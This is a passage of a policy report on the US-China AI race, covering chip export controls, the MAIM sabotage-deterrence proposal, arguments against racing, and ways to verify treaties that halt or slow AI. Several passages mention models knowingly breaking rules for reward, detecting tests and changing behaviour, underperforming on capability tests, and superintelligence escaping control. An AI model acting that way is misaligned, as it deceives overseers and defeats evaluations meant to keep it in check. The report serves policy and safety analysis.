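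AI is harder to count than missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and tests of what it can do are imprecise. China faces more of this uncertainty, because American agencies can download and test many of the best Chinese models, while China can't do the same with the models that American companies keep private. Beijing may therefore be more likely than Washington to believe wrongly that its rival has a hidden lead.

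Rendall and his co-authors doubt that a race has begun, partly because neither country has imposed the level of secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. But they warn that talk of a race could push China into one. There is already a small sign of this. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the American Action Plan came out in July 2025. A Chinese participant there said the plan's first line, about a race for dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

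### Chip controls as a test

Export controls on chips are the clearest case of one government acting on AI because of the other. The United States has tightened and loosened them several times since 2022.

| Date | What Washington did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips | Nvidia designed chips such as the H800, with slower connections, to stay within the limits |
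| October 2023 | Extended the limits to those chips | Nvidia designed the much weaker H20 |
| April 2025 | Stopped sales of the H20 | Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion |
| July and August 2025 | Allowed the H20 again, in return for 15% of the revenue | Beijing discouraged companies from buying it |
| December 2025 | Said it would allow the more powerful H200, for 25% of the revenue | Beijing limited imports |
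| November 2026 | Required licenses for chips in foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies | Existing data centers have until mid-February 2027 to get a license |

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20 chips in the quarter when the ban began. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, after Washington had lifted the ban, it sold about $50 million worth. Nvidia blamed the lack of orders on geopolitics and stronger Chinese competitors.

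China has reacted to the controls. In May 2024 it set up its third state fund for the chip industry, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), slightly more than the first two funds combined. Triolo describes Chinese bans on exporting critical minerals and rare earths as retaliation. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls the pattern a "snowball effect," in which tougher American measures lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. This evidence meets the reaction condition for chips and their raw materials, but it is much harder to show that either government has sped up work on AGI itself because of the other.

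The American reversals are hard to reconcile with a race to AGI. An H200 has nearly seven times the processing performance of an H20 by the Commerce Department's measure. A country determined to build AGI first would not sell its rival the main ingredient. Rendall and his co-authors cite the H200 decision as evidence that Washington has not consistently raced. Sacks argued in defense that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to push China into making its own. That is a reasonable strategy for a country competing to supply the world with technology, but it is risky in a race to AGI.

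The rule of November 16, 2026 closed a large gap that had let Chinese companies rent advanced chips in other countries when they couldn't buy them. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, supplied Chinese firms with computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia, and investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the rule, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

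According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the rule requires exporters to get a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Total processing performance is a chip's speed multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. The largest American clusters have hundreds of thousands of chips.

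The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American companies' operations there. But it formally repeals most of Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, including the controls on exporting model weights.

The Commerce Department's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had just criticized Commerce for acting late on Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick, the commerce secretary, may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. His remark suggests that AI was one of several interests and had to be weighed against trade.

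### Whether the controls bought time

The controls can't have added many months to the American lead so far. The best Chinese models trail the best public American ones by roughly three to eight months, depending on the test. If Chinese companies would at most have caught up without the controls, the controls have added at most about eight months, and American companies' larger budgets must explain some of that gap too. The figure could be higher if China would otherwise have taken the lead.

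The export controls have probably done more to limit how much AI China can run. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. A single large American cluster can use that many, and Nvidia's chips are better. Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He had every reason to welcome more chips, so his complaint is good evidence that the controls hurt.

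The same shortage led Chinese companies to use their chips more efficiently. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which drew worldwide attention to Chinese AI, on 2,048 H800s, the chips Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules. Phenomenal World (2025) judges that the restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Triolo goes further, considering the policy a failure that will cost the chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars.

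Triolo's verdict seems too strong. China was already trying to make its own chips and had created its first state chip fund in 2014, so the controls sped up a policy that would have continued anyway. Chinese laboratories also publish many of their efficient methods, which American companies can use on far more hardware. And if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are right that Chinese laboratories copy their models through distillation, part of China's progress depends on American models and is weak evidence of its independence. Chip controls do little to stop distillation, which requires access to a model's answers but few chips.

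The controls therefore seem to have both kept China short of computing power and given its government and companies a stronger reason to stop depending on American suppliers. The shortage helps the United States now, but the controls will hurt it later if Chinese chips become good enough to replace Nvidia's in China and compete with them abroad. By this reasoning, people who expect AGI within a few years have more reason to support the controls than people who expect it to take decades.

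Even a lead of a few months could be valuable if the United States used it to make AI safer, as Aschenbrenner proposed in 2024. Rendall and his co-authors reply that this assumes the government wants to use its lead that way, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

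## Sabotage, preventive war and the case that nobody wins

Export controls slow a rival's AI program without damaging anything the rival already has. A government that expected its rival to gain permanent dominance would have reason to go much further. If Beijing believed that an American AGI would leave China permanently at Washington's mercy, it would want to stop the project before the Americans finished. Washington would have the same motive if China were ahead. A country that advertises AGI as the key to supremacy therefore gives its rivals a reason to attack.

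A preventive attack is a strike on a rival that isn't about to attack but may soon be too strong to resist. Israel carried one out in 1981, when it bombed an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. Iraq couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons, but the United States and China could.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, proposes turning this urge to attack into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, who had bought the newspaper advertisement about "the AI War" only weeks before. They argue that no great power will accept a rival building superintelligence alone, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it controls the system and endanger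 everyone if it loses control. Other states therefore have reason to sabotage the project, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to begin.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that threats of sabotage will arise whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, which is meant to make them more predictable. After spying on a project, a worried state would climb a ladder of attacks, giving its rival a chance to back down at each step:

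1. Covert sabotage, such as tampering with a model during training
2. Open cyberattacks on the developer's computers
3. Physical attacks on data centers
4. Wider hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI

Hendrycks's main example of a step that would justify sabotage is an "intelligence recursion," in which thousands of AIs design their successors without human researchers.

The threats can keep the peace only if each government knows roughly what would provoke the other and sees enough of the other's work to tell a dangerous project from a data center that runs a chatbot. Both countries' projects must stay vulnerable, so Hendrycks and his co-authors advise against defenses so heavy that they look like preparation for a breakout. They also recommend putting data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill few civilians. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this arrangement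 to last only some years, until governments can agree on something easier to verify.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could destroy enough of the other's nuclear weapons to prevent a devastating counterattack. The two are less alike than the name suggests.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
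|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response? | A nuclear attack, which nobody could miss | A judgment that a rival's project is becoming dangerous |
| What does the response do? | Punishes the attacker afterward | Damages the project before it succeeds |
| How certain is it? | Nearly certain, because some weapons would survive | Uncertain, because the project may survive or recover |
| How long is there to respond? | Minutes before missiles land, but surviving weapons can wait | Perhaps months, perhaps days |
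| What if a state hides or disperses its assets? | Hidden weapons survive a first strike, which discourages one | Hidden projects escape sabotage, which encourages early attacks |

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, concludes that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War because it depends on both sides being ready to strike first, whereas peace during the Cold War depended on both knowing that a first strike would fail.

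Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics shouldn't judge a system of prevention by the standards of retaliation. Their model is the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program. A saboteur can stay anonymous, because a developer who expects a project to fail has less reason to start it. That answers the complaint that governments might be unable to trace an attack. But Iran is a poor guide to what would happen between two nuclear powers, since the United States could attack it without fearing nuclear retaliation.

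### Recognizing the moment to strike

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney begin their comparison with a nuclear attack, which crosses a clear red line. An intelligence recursion could be hard to recognize even from inside the company. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already do a crucial part of AI engineering. A developer could hand over a little more of the research with each new model, and no single step would seem to justify an attack. Public statements don't settle the matter either. Zhipu says it wants its next model to be "fully self-training," which could mean many autonomous AI researchers or a model that writes some of its own training data.

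Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the US power grid. However, a government knows that something has happened when its power grid fails, while with AI it may not know whether its rival has done anything.

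False alarms and missed projects could both be disastrous. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American spies seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and mistaking this for a superintelligence project. They could also miss a real project that relied on a better algorithm instead of more chips. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 for much the same reason.

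False alarms would be common if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival is starting a recursion. Spies detect a recursion 90% of the time, but they also raise the alarm in 10% of the years without one. Only about 32% of their alarms would be correct, so if every alarm led to an attack, about two out of three attacks would hit a harmless project. If inspections cut the false alarm rate to 1%, about 83% of alarms would be correct.

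*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out a circular problem with getting those inspections. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to admit inspectors, but a state can't credibly threaten to punish activity that only inspectors would reveal. It might instead have to threaten targets that are easier to identify, including ones unrelated to AI.

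Even an accurate warning could come too late. Arnold worries about a breakthrough that takes days, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Progress in 2026 has been closer to the slower timescale. AI first broke into AISI's weakly defended test network about eight months before the reported break-ins to its much better defended one. But AISI tested only the models it was allowed to test, and a recursion would happen inside a company.

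### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, RAND, 2025) raises a more basic objection, that a state loses about as much by halting its own program as it would if a rival sabotaged the program. Even if sabotage worked 90% of the time, a state that carried on would have a 10% chance of succeeding, while stopping would leave it with none. The threat therefore deters only if sabotage does the state further harm, such as wasting the money it has spent or starting a wider war.

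This objection is strong when a state decides alone, but weaker if each state stops only if the other does, because each then gains protection from the other's superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar point when they describe deterrence as a path to cooperation. They doubt that rivals would accept voluntary limits without a means of detecting and stopping violations, which sabotage provides.

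MIRI doubts sabotage would do more than delay a determined country. Developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect deterrence to slow AI but not halt it permanently.

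Delay can still be valuable. Suppose a project needs 12 months of work and a rival attacks it every six months. If each attack destroys two months of progress, the project finishes after 16 months. If each destroys five, it finishes after 42. The attacks stop the project completely only if each one destroys all six months of progress. Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM would be worthwhile even against a rival that refused to stop, since the rival would have to spend money on protection and might choose less dangerous methods.

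The United States and China may not be able to inflict that much damage on each other. Mazarr argues that neither could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja counter that frontier projects need enormous data centers, which give off too much heat to hide easily underground. They add that a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. An attacker might therefore cause a long delay by hitting a few large sites or chip factories. But some of the most important factories are in Taiwan, where an attack could start the war that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

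### Should data centers be easy to attack?

Mazarr would replace threats with what he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. They would also disperse and protect their AI infrastructure and prepare society for cyberattacks and other AI-related emergencies. Frelinger and Mueller also favor a more resilient AI industry and add that the United States should develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons.

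Protecting AI projects against sabotage conflicts directly with MAIM, which needs them to stay vulnerable. If a data center is well protected against foreign saboteurs, a rival might give up on attacking it, but a desperate rival might resort to a more dangerous attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left. But a laboratory that leaves its systems open to saboteurs also leaves them open to thieves, who could spread a dangerous model.

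Mazarr's choice makes sense if superintelligence arrives in many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single step gives anyone total victory. He thinks both governments currently expect roughly this. A promise not to attack would be much harder to believe if either government thought it was about to lose everything.

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller considers discouraging attacks by threatening retaliation or offering rewards for peace, such as shared technology, as well as through military protection. Retaliation works poorly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish. Sharing technology avoids this problem but gives away part of the leading country's advantage.

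### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes, as people who want to race to superintelligence do, that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The paper also assumes that governments understand this and want above all to survive. It argues that, under those assumptions, a state would have to overcome three dangers to win the race.

The first is war. A racing state could avoid a serious risk of attack only if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence would do, didn't know how close it was, or thought they could win themselves. If rivals didn't understand superintelligence, there would be little need to race them. It would be very hard to hide the progress of a project that used so many chips and so much electricity. And if rivals thought they could win, the race would have to be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.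 Theft doesn't solve the problem, since rivals that can steal the technology will keep up, and the others will have more reason to attack.

If AI can give one country a decisive advantage, it will also be harder to control. If a country pulled ahead gradually, others would have time to steal its technology or intervene. A decisive lead is therefore more likely to come from a sudden jump, which would leave researchers little time to learn to control a much more capable system. And if the system could overpower foreign armies, losing control of it would endanger its owner too.

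Even a country that won the race and kept control of its AGI could lose its democracy. The company leaders or officials in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country as over foreign ones.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that rational states would prefer mutual restraint, but the amount of trust this requires depends heavily on the probabilities and payoffs assumed. In one of their examples, the American government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. It would hold back only if it was more than 90% sure that China would too. Their table of payoffs requires much less trust. A state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races, so it should hold back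 if it is just 11% sure that its rival will.

The first example leaves out the dangers of war and dictatorship. If those dangers raised the total risk of racing to 50%, the United States would need to be only 50% sure that China would hold back. The case for restraint therefore depends on how strong the evidence is that racing is dangerous. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is.

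Their argument also doesn't apply to everyone who wants to race. If James Fearon is right that AGI can't defeat a nuclear deterrent, a rival has less reason to start a war over it, but a country could still want AGI for economic growth or better conventional weapons. Katzke and Futerman accept that competing for a general technological lead is different from racing to superintelligence, but a rival may struggle to tell the two apart.

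### Three risks of racing

In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues made a broader case against racing that doesn't depend on superintelligence being decisive. They identified three risks: a rival could win, the race could start a war, and everyone could lose control of the AI.

A rival could win the race, since Chinese models trail American ones by only months. But this risk argues against racing only if American efforts would make China try harder. If China would race anyway, the risk is a reason for the United States to go faster. Rendall and his co-authors don't think China is racing yet, so they see a danger that the United States will provoke it into racing.

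The evidence on war is mostly indirect. States have fought preventive wars when they feared a rival's rise. A race would also encourage armies to automate decisions, perhaps including nuclear ones. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating a launch. Secret cyberattacks could leave one side unaware that its weapons no longer worked, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which players who fell behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. But players in such games risk nothing, and the designers choose which options to offer them.

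Rendall and his co-authors also give reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the program, and it is hard to imagine a government starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. IAPS puts the chance that China would recognize the threat at about 70%, and recognition would be only the first step toward sabotage. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, so governments sometimes accept that risk when they think the balance of power is at stake.

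Experts disagree about whether a faster race would make war more or less likely. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI, when neither side knows how close the other is, so quick and open progress could be safer than a long wait. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues that speed itself leads companies and governments to cut corners. Kreps's argument depends on openness, which seems unlikely to survive in a race that both governments consider vital to their security.

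The evidence for the risk of losing control is more direct, because researchers can observe how today's models behave. Some models knowingly break rules to get a reward. Many can tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behavior as a result, so a good test result is less reassuring. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043. This evidence doesn't prove that a superintelligence would escape control. But even if most of the risk has other causes, a race adds to it by taking time and people away from safety research and making it harder for the two countries to share what they learn.

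### Whether a lead buys safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion from the danger of losing control. In 2024 he argued that the United States should build a large lead so that it could later "cash in" part of it to work on safety. A developer six months ahead could spend four months on safety and still finish first, as long as its rival didn't steal the model or speed up. Washington could also use its lead as leverage to negotiate international safety rules.

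Katzke and Futerman's account of war exposes a problem with this plan. A lead long enough to allow for safety work may also be long enough to make a rival consider an attack, while a lead too short to alarm anyone leaves little time for that work. Rendall and his co-authors add that Aschenbrenner's plan requires either that China let the United States finish and then accept American terms, or that the United States disarm China without unbearable losses.

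The present American lead hasn't provoked an attack, so Beijing evidently tolerates a modest lead. That would probably change if it came to believe what Aschenbrenner believes about the value of a lead.

Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that China's progress makes international collaboration the rational American response. Their case gets stronger as the American lead shrinks. A government with a lead of only a few months would be unwise to count on solving a problem in that time when nobody knows how long it will take. It could still use those months for particular tasks, such as testing a finished model before anyone deploys it.

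### When only one side holds back

A country that holds back alone could let a less careful rival win. Rendall and his co-authors take this risk seriously because, if many developers can build superintelligence, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone. A 2020 study they cite found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, including several whose leaders dismissed safety concerns. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would therefore not cover every developer, although few of those programs could have afforded frontier training.

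MAIM offers some protection here, since a state that stops its own project can keep the ability to sabotage a rival's. The Lowy Institute instead expects fear to push each side to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the other can. Sabotage can give a frightened state more time while AGI is still years away, but in the final weeks each side may find it quicker to switch on its own system than to sabotage its rival's.

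The careful side may also do better than it expects. RAND argues that firms or nations that lose the sprint to advanced AI could pull ahead later if they were better at withstanding and recovering from AI-related disruption. The argument applies to intermediate cases, in which accidents are serious but the winner can't dominate everyone else. Resilience wouldn't help a country whose rival had gained a decisive advantage, or anyone if the rival's AI escaped control.

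The choice also depends on how bad defeat would be. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that thinking like that behind the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when considering the first atomic test, saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States builds superintelligence because a 20% chance of a Chinese one seems worse than a 10% chance of losing control of its own. If China would keep control of its system, and American leaders thought living under Chinese dominance was half as bad as extinction, the two risks would be equally bad. If they thought it was less than half as bad, holding back would be better, even without any promise from Beijing.

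## Agreements to halt or slow development, and how to verify them

A country that holds back on development could lose to a less careful rival. An agreement to halt or slow development could prevent this, but only if each side could verify that the other was complying. What they would need to verify depends on what they agree to limit.

### Four kinds of limit

A halt forbids training models beyond a fixed size. Inspectors have to measure how much computation each training run uses. They also have to monitor research, because a better method can make a small run as good as a large one.

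A capability ceiling allows progress up to a set level, such as the ability to do an AI researcher's job. This addresses the danger more directly, but inspectors have to test each model, and a model that detects a test might perform below its actual ability. A developer could also cross the ceiling by accident, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

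A pace limit caps AI development and raises the cap on a schedule. The parties need a measure of progress that stays meaningful for years, and each has to check that the other isn't ahead of schedule. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed versions of pace limits for companies.

A ban on particular uses, such as letting AI design its successors, does not restrict the models themselves. To verify such a ban, inspectors have to know what the models are doing for their users, which is the most intrusive thing to check.

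### A draft treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a fifteen-article treaty to halt development. They expect that the halt might have to last for decades.

Article I would commit each country not to build superintelligence or let anyone in its territory do so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the treaty would treat any unauthorized training above its limits as an attempt to build it. Under Article III, the United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and either could veto the technical agency beneath it. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections through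 a side arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

Article IV sets the limits on training:

| Computation used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approved methods only, with written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| More than 10²³ of further training on an existing model | Banned |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions such as medical AI and self-driving cars |

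Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 66 times as much compute as the upper limit, and Kimi K2.5 nearly six times as much. People could keep using both models, but nobody could train another like them. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and because training methods would keep improving before a treaty took effect.

Articles V to VII deal with chips. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities open to inspectors. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, and large data centers could stay where they are. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data center, and countries outside the treaty generally couldn't buy any. If inspectors couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, its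 owner would have to switch it off.

These limits would fail if researchers kept finding ways to train good models on fewer chips. Article VIII therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient chips. Countries would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work, though research on particular applications such as drug discovery could continue. Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, and that probably only hundreds of them are critical to frontier development.

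Article X protects whistleblowers and allows surprise inspections. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues modeled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that convention's council votes to stop it. If a council of two used that rule, neither country could block an inspection alone.

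Article XI would give an accused country five days to explain itself. If diplomacy and sanctions failed, Article XII would let any member sabotage a dangerous project, seize its chips or bomb its data centers, and the other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. That would turn the threats in MAIM into law. The threat is believable against a small country, but against the United States or China it carries the same risk of nuclear war as MAIM.

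The technical agency would test new models to see whether the limits still made sense (Article XIII), and the council would review the treaty every three years (Article XIV). Under Article XV a country could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It is unclear who could enforce this requirement on a departing superpower.

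Scher and colleagues accept that neither government would sign this agreement today. They suggest starting with hotlines and joint declarations, then adding advance notice of large training runs, and introducing binding limits only after that.

### Plan A

*AI 2040*, usually called Plan A, describes a way to slow AI progress without stopping it. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, reached Vice President JD Vance. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on the plan on July 9, 2026, and lists Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, among its six authors. The plan is a recommendation written as a story, in which the United States and China show restraint and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

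The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They then locate existing chips and move them to data centers that both sides can audit. The project estimates that they could find 98.5% of these chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed to the scenario. Existing companies keep training models at the monitored sites, and the two countries together raise the limit on how capable the models can be. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts and use millions of copies to work on alignment.

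| | Draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | Training computation | Capability, under a rising ceiling |
| New frontier models | None | Yes, at monitored sites |
| Duration | Until alignment and related problems are solved | Superintelligence in about 2040 |
| Research on training methods | Restricted | Published, with progress steered toward using more chips |
| Hidden chips | Every cluster above 16 H100s must be declared | About 1.5% of existing chips may stay hidden |

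The two groups differ most over whether it would be safe to build AI as capable as the best human experts. Plan A relies on keeping such AIs in sealed data centers, watched by other AIs and people, until researchers can trust them more. Scher and colleagues consider counting on AI to solve alignment an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may not be able to solve it quickly and more capable ones would be more dangerous to use. The case for Plan A's speed is that governments may abandon a halt, and that cheaper chips and better methods will make cheating easier.

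The groups also disagree about research. Plan A would let research spread and have the legal developers progress mainly by using more chips, because a hidden project can copy a published algorithm but not a data center. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal that gives both countries time to make AI safe without fearing that the other is cutting corners.

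### How quickly a cheat could cross the line

An H100 chip running at half its peak speed, using the eight-bit numbers that make training fastest, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The number of seconds a cluster needs to reach a threshold is the threshold divided by the cluster's total speed, which is 10¹⁵ times the number of chips.

| H100s | Time to 10²² | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to GPT-5's estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
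|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 132 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | 21 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 11 weeks |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 8 days |

Sixteen chips, the most anyone could legally keep undeclared, would take two years to reach the upper limit. But a government that hid 10,000 could cross it in just over a day and match GPT-5's training in 11 weeks. Hiding that many is plausible, since Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

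More efficient training would make the limit ineffective without a hidden site. Historically, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, matching GPT-5 would take about 8 × 10²³ operations four years after its release, which is under the limit. Sixteen undeclared chips could do that in 20 months, and 1,000 hidden ones in ten days. A single breakthrough can also produce roughly two years' worth of these gains at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. A research ban would slow these gains, but it would have to keep working for as long as the treaty lasted.

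The limit on further training of existing models looks weaker still. Sixteen chips can perform 10²³ operations in 73 days, so the owner of a legal cluster could exceed the limit unnoticed with any open-weight model small enough to train on that cluster.

In Plan A's scenario, a covert Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, which could cross the draft treaty's upper limit in half an hour. Plan A tolerates this because the world has around 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029. It calculates that the hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is somewhat reassuring if the danger is a rival pulling ahead, but much less so if, as MIRI believes, one misaligned superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone.

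### Counting chips and inspecting data centers

Chips are the easiest part of AI to count. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by the UN's scientific advisers, describes compute as one of the most promising areas for verification, partly because frontier AI requires it. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Investigators could require owners to register their chips and compare the registrations with sales records.

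Inspectors would then visit the sites, count the chips, and install cameras and seals to make sure none are removed. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), this could begin immediately if the host country let the inspectors in. Chips could instead report their own location, but current chips aren't secure enough to stop a government from faking the reports.

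Smaller undeclared sites are harder to find. A hundred thousand H100s draw 70 megawatts before cooling, enough to show up in satellite images and electricity records. A thousand draw 0.7 megawatts, which an ordinary industrial building could use. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* suggests also checking building permits, job advertisements and water use. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to register clusters of 10,000 chips on the first day, of 1,000 by day 10 and of 100 by day 100. They expect clusters of 16 to take until the second year, well past their own treaty's 120-day deadline.

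Inspectors can't be sure they have found every site, however many they find. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, lists this difficulty of proving a negative among the main challenges, along with the conflict between openness and security, since a country that shows inspectors more also gives them more that they might steal.

### Checking what a computation was for

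A camera can show that a chip is in its rack, but not whether it is running a finished model for customers or training a forbidden one. One crude solution is to connect the chips with slow cables. With the methods of 2025, training required chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model did, so slow cables would prevent training but still allow finished models to run. New methods could make training possible over slow cables, which is one reason the draft treaty restricts research on distributed training.

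Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from MIRI, proposes a more precise check that doesn't require either side to trust the other's chips:

1. Devices on the data center's cables, called network taps, turn the passing data into hashes. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal what the data says.
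2. The inspecting country receives the hashes, while the operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some records at random. The operator has to load the originals into a sealed computer system, which checks them against the hashes.
4. The system reruns the computations and reports only what both sides agreed to disclose, such as whether the operator used an approved model.

Inspectors can rely on a small random sample of computations, because an operator who cheats repeatedly has to avoid detection every time. If they check one computation in a thousand at random, an operator who runs 5,000 forbidden ones has a 99.3% chance of having at least one checked. This assumes that the taps capture all the traffic and that inspectors can recognize a violation.

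Accidental errors cause trouble for the same reason. If inspectors reran a million computations a day and faulty equipment spoiled one in a million, they would face about one false alarm a day. Cankaya therefore wants the two countries to agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch, so that a hardware fault doesn't end the treaty and neither country can pass off cheating as a hardware fault.

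Much of this equipment is at an early stage. In April 2026, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues set out the method for the taps in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that participants in a workshop that month were still deciding how to build small demonstrations. By the middle of the year, the engineering firm Amodo was working on a pilot with a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo builds these tools, so it has an interest in demand for them.

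The task has also become harder since MIRI drafted its treaty. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models couldn't do much to advance superintelligence merely by running, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Now that coding agents help build new models, an agreement would probably also have to cover how people use existing ones.

### Spies, interviews and whistleblowers

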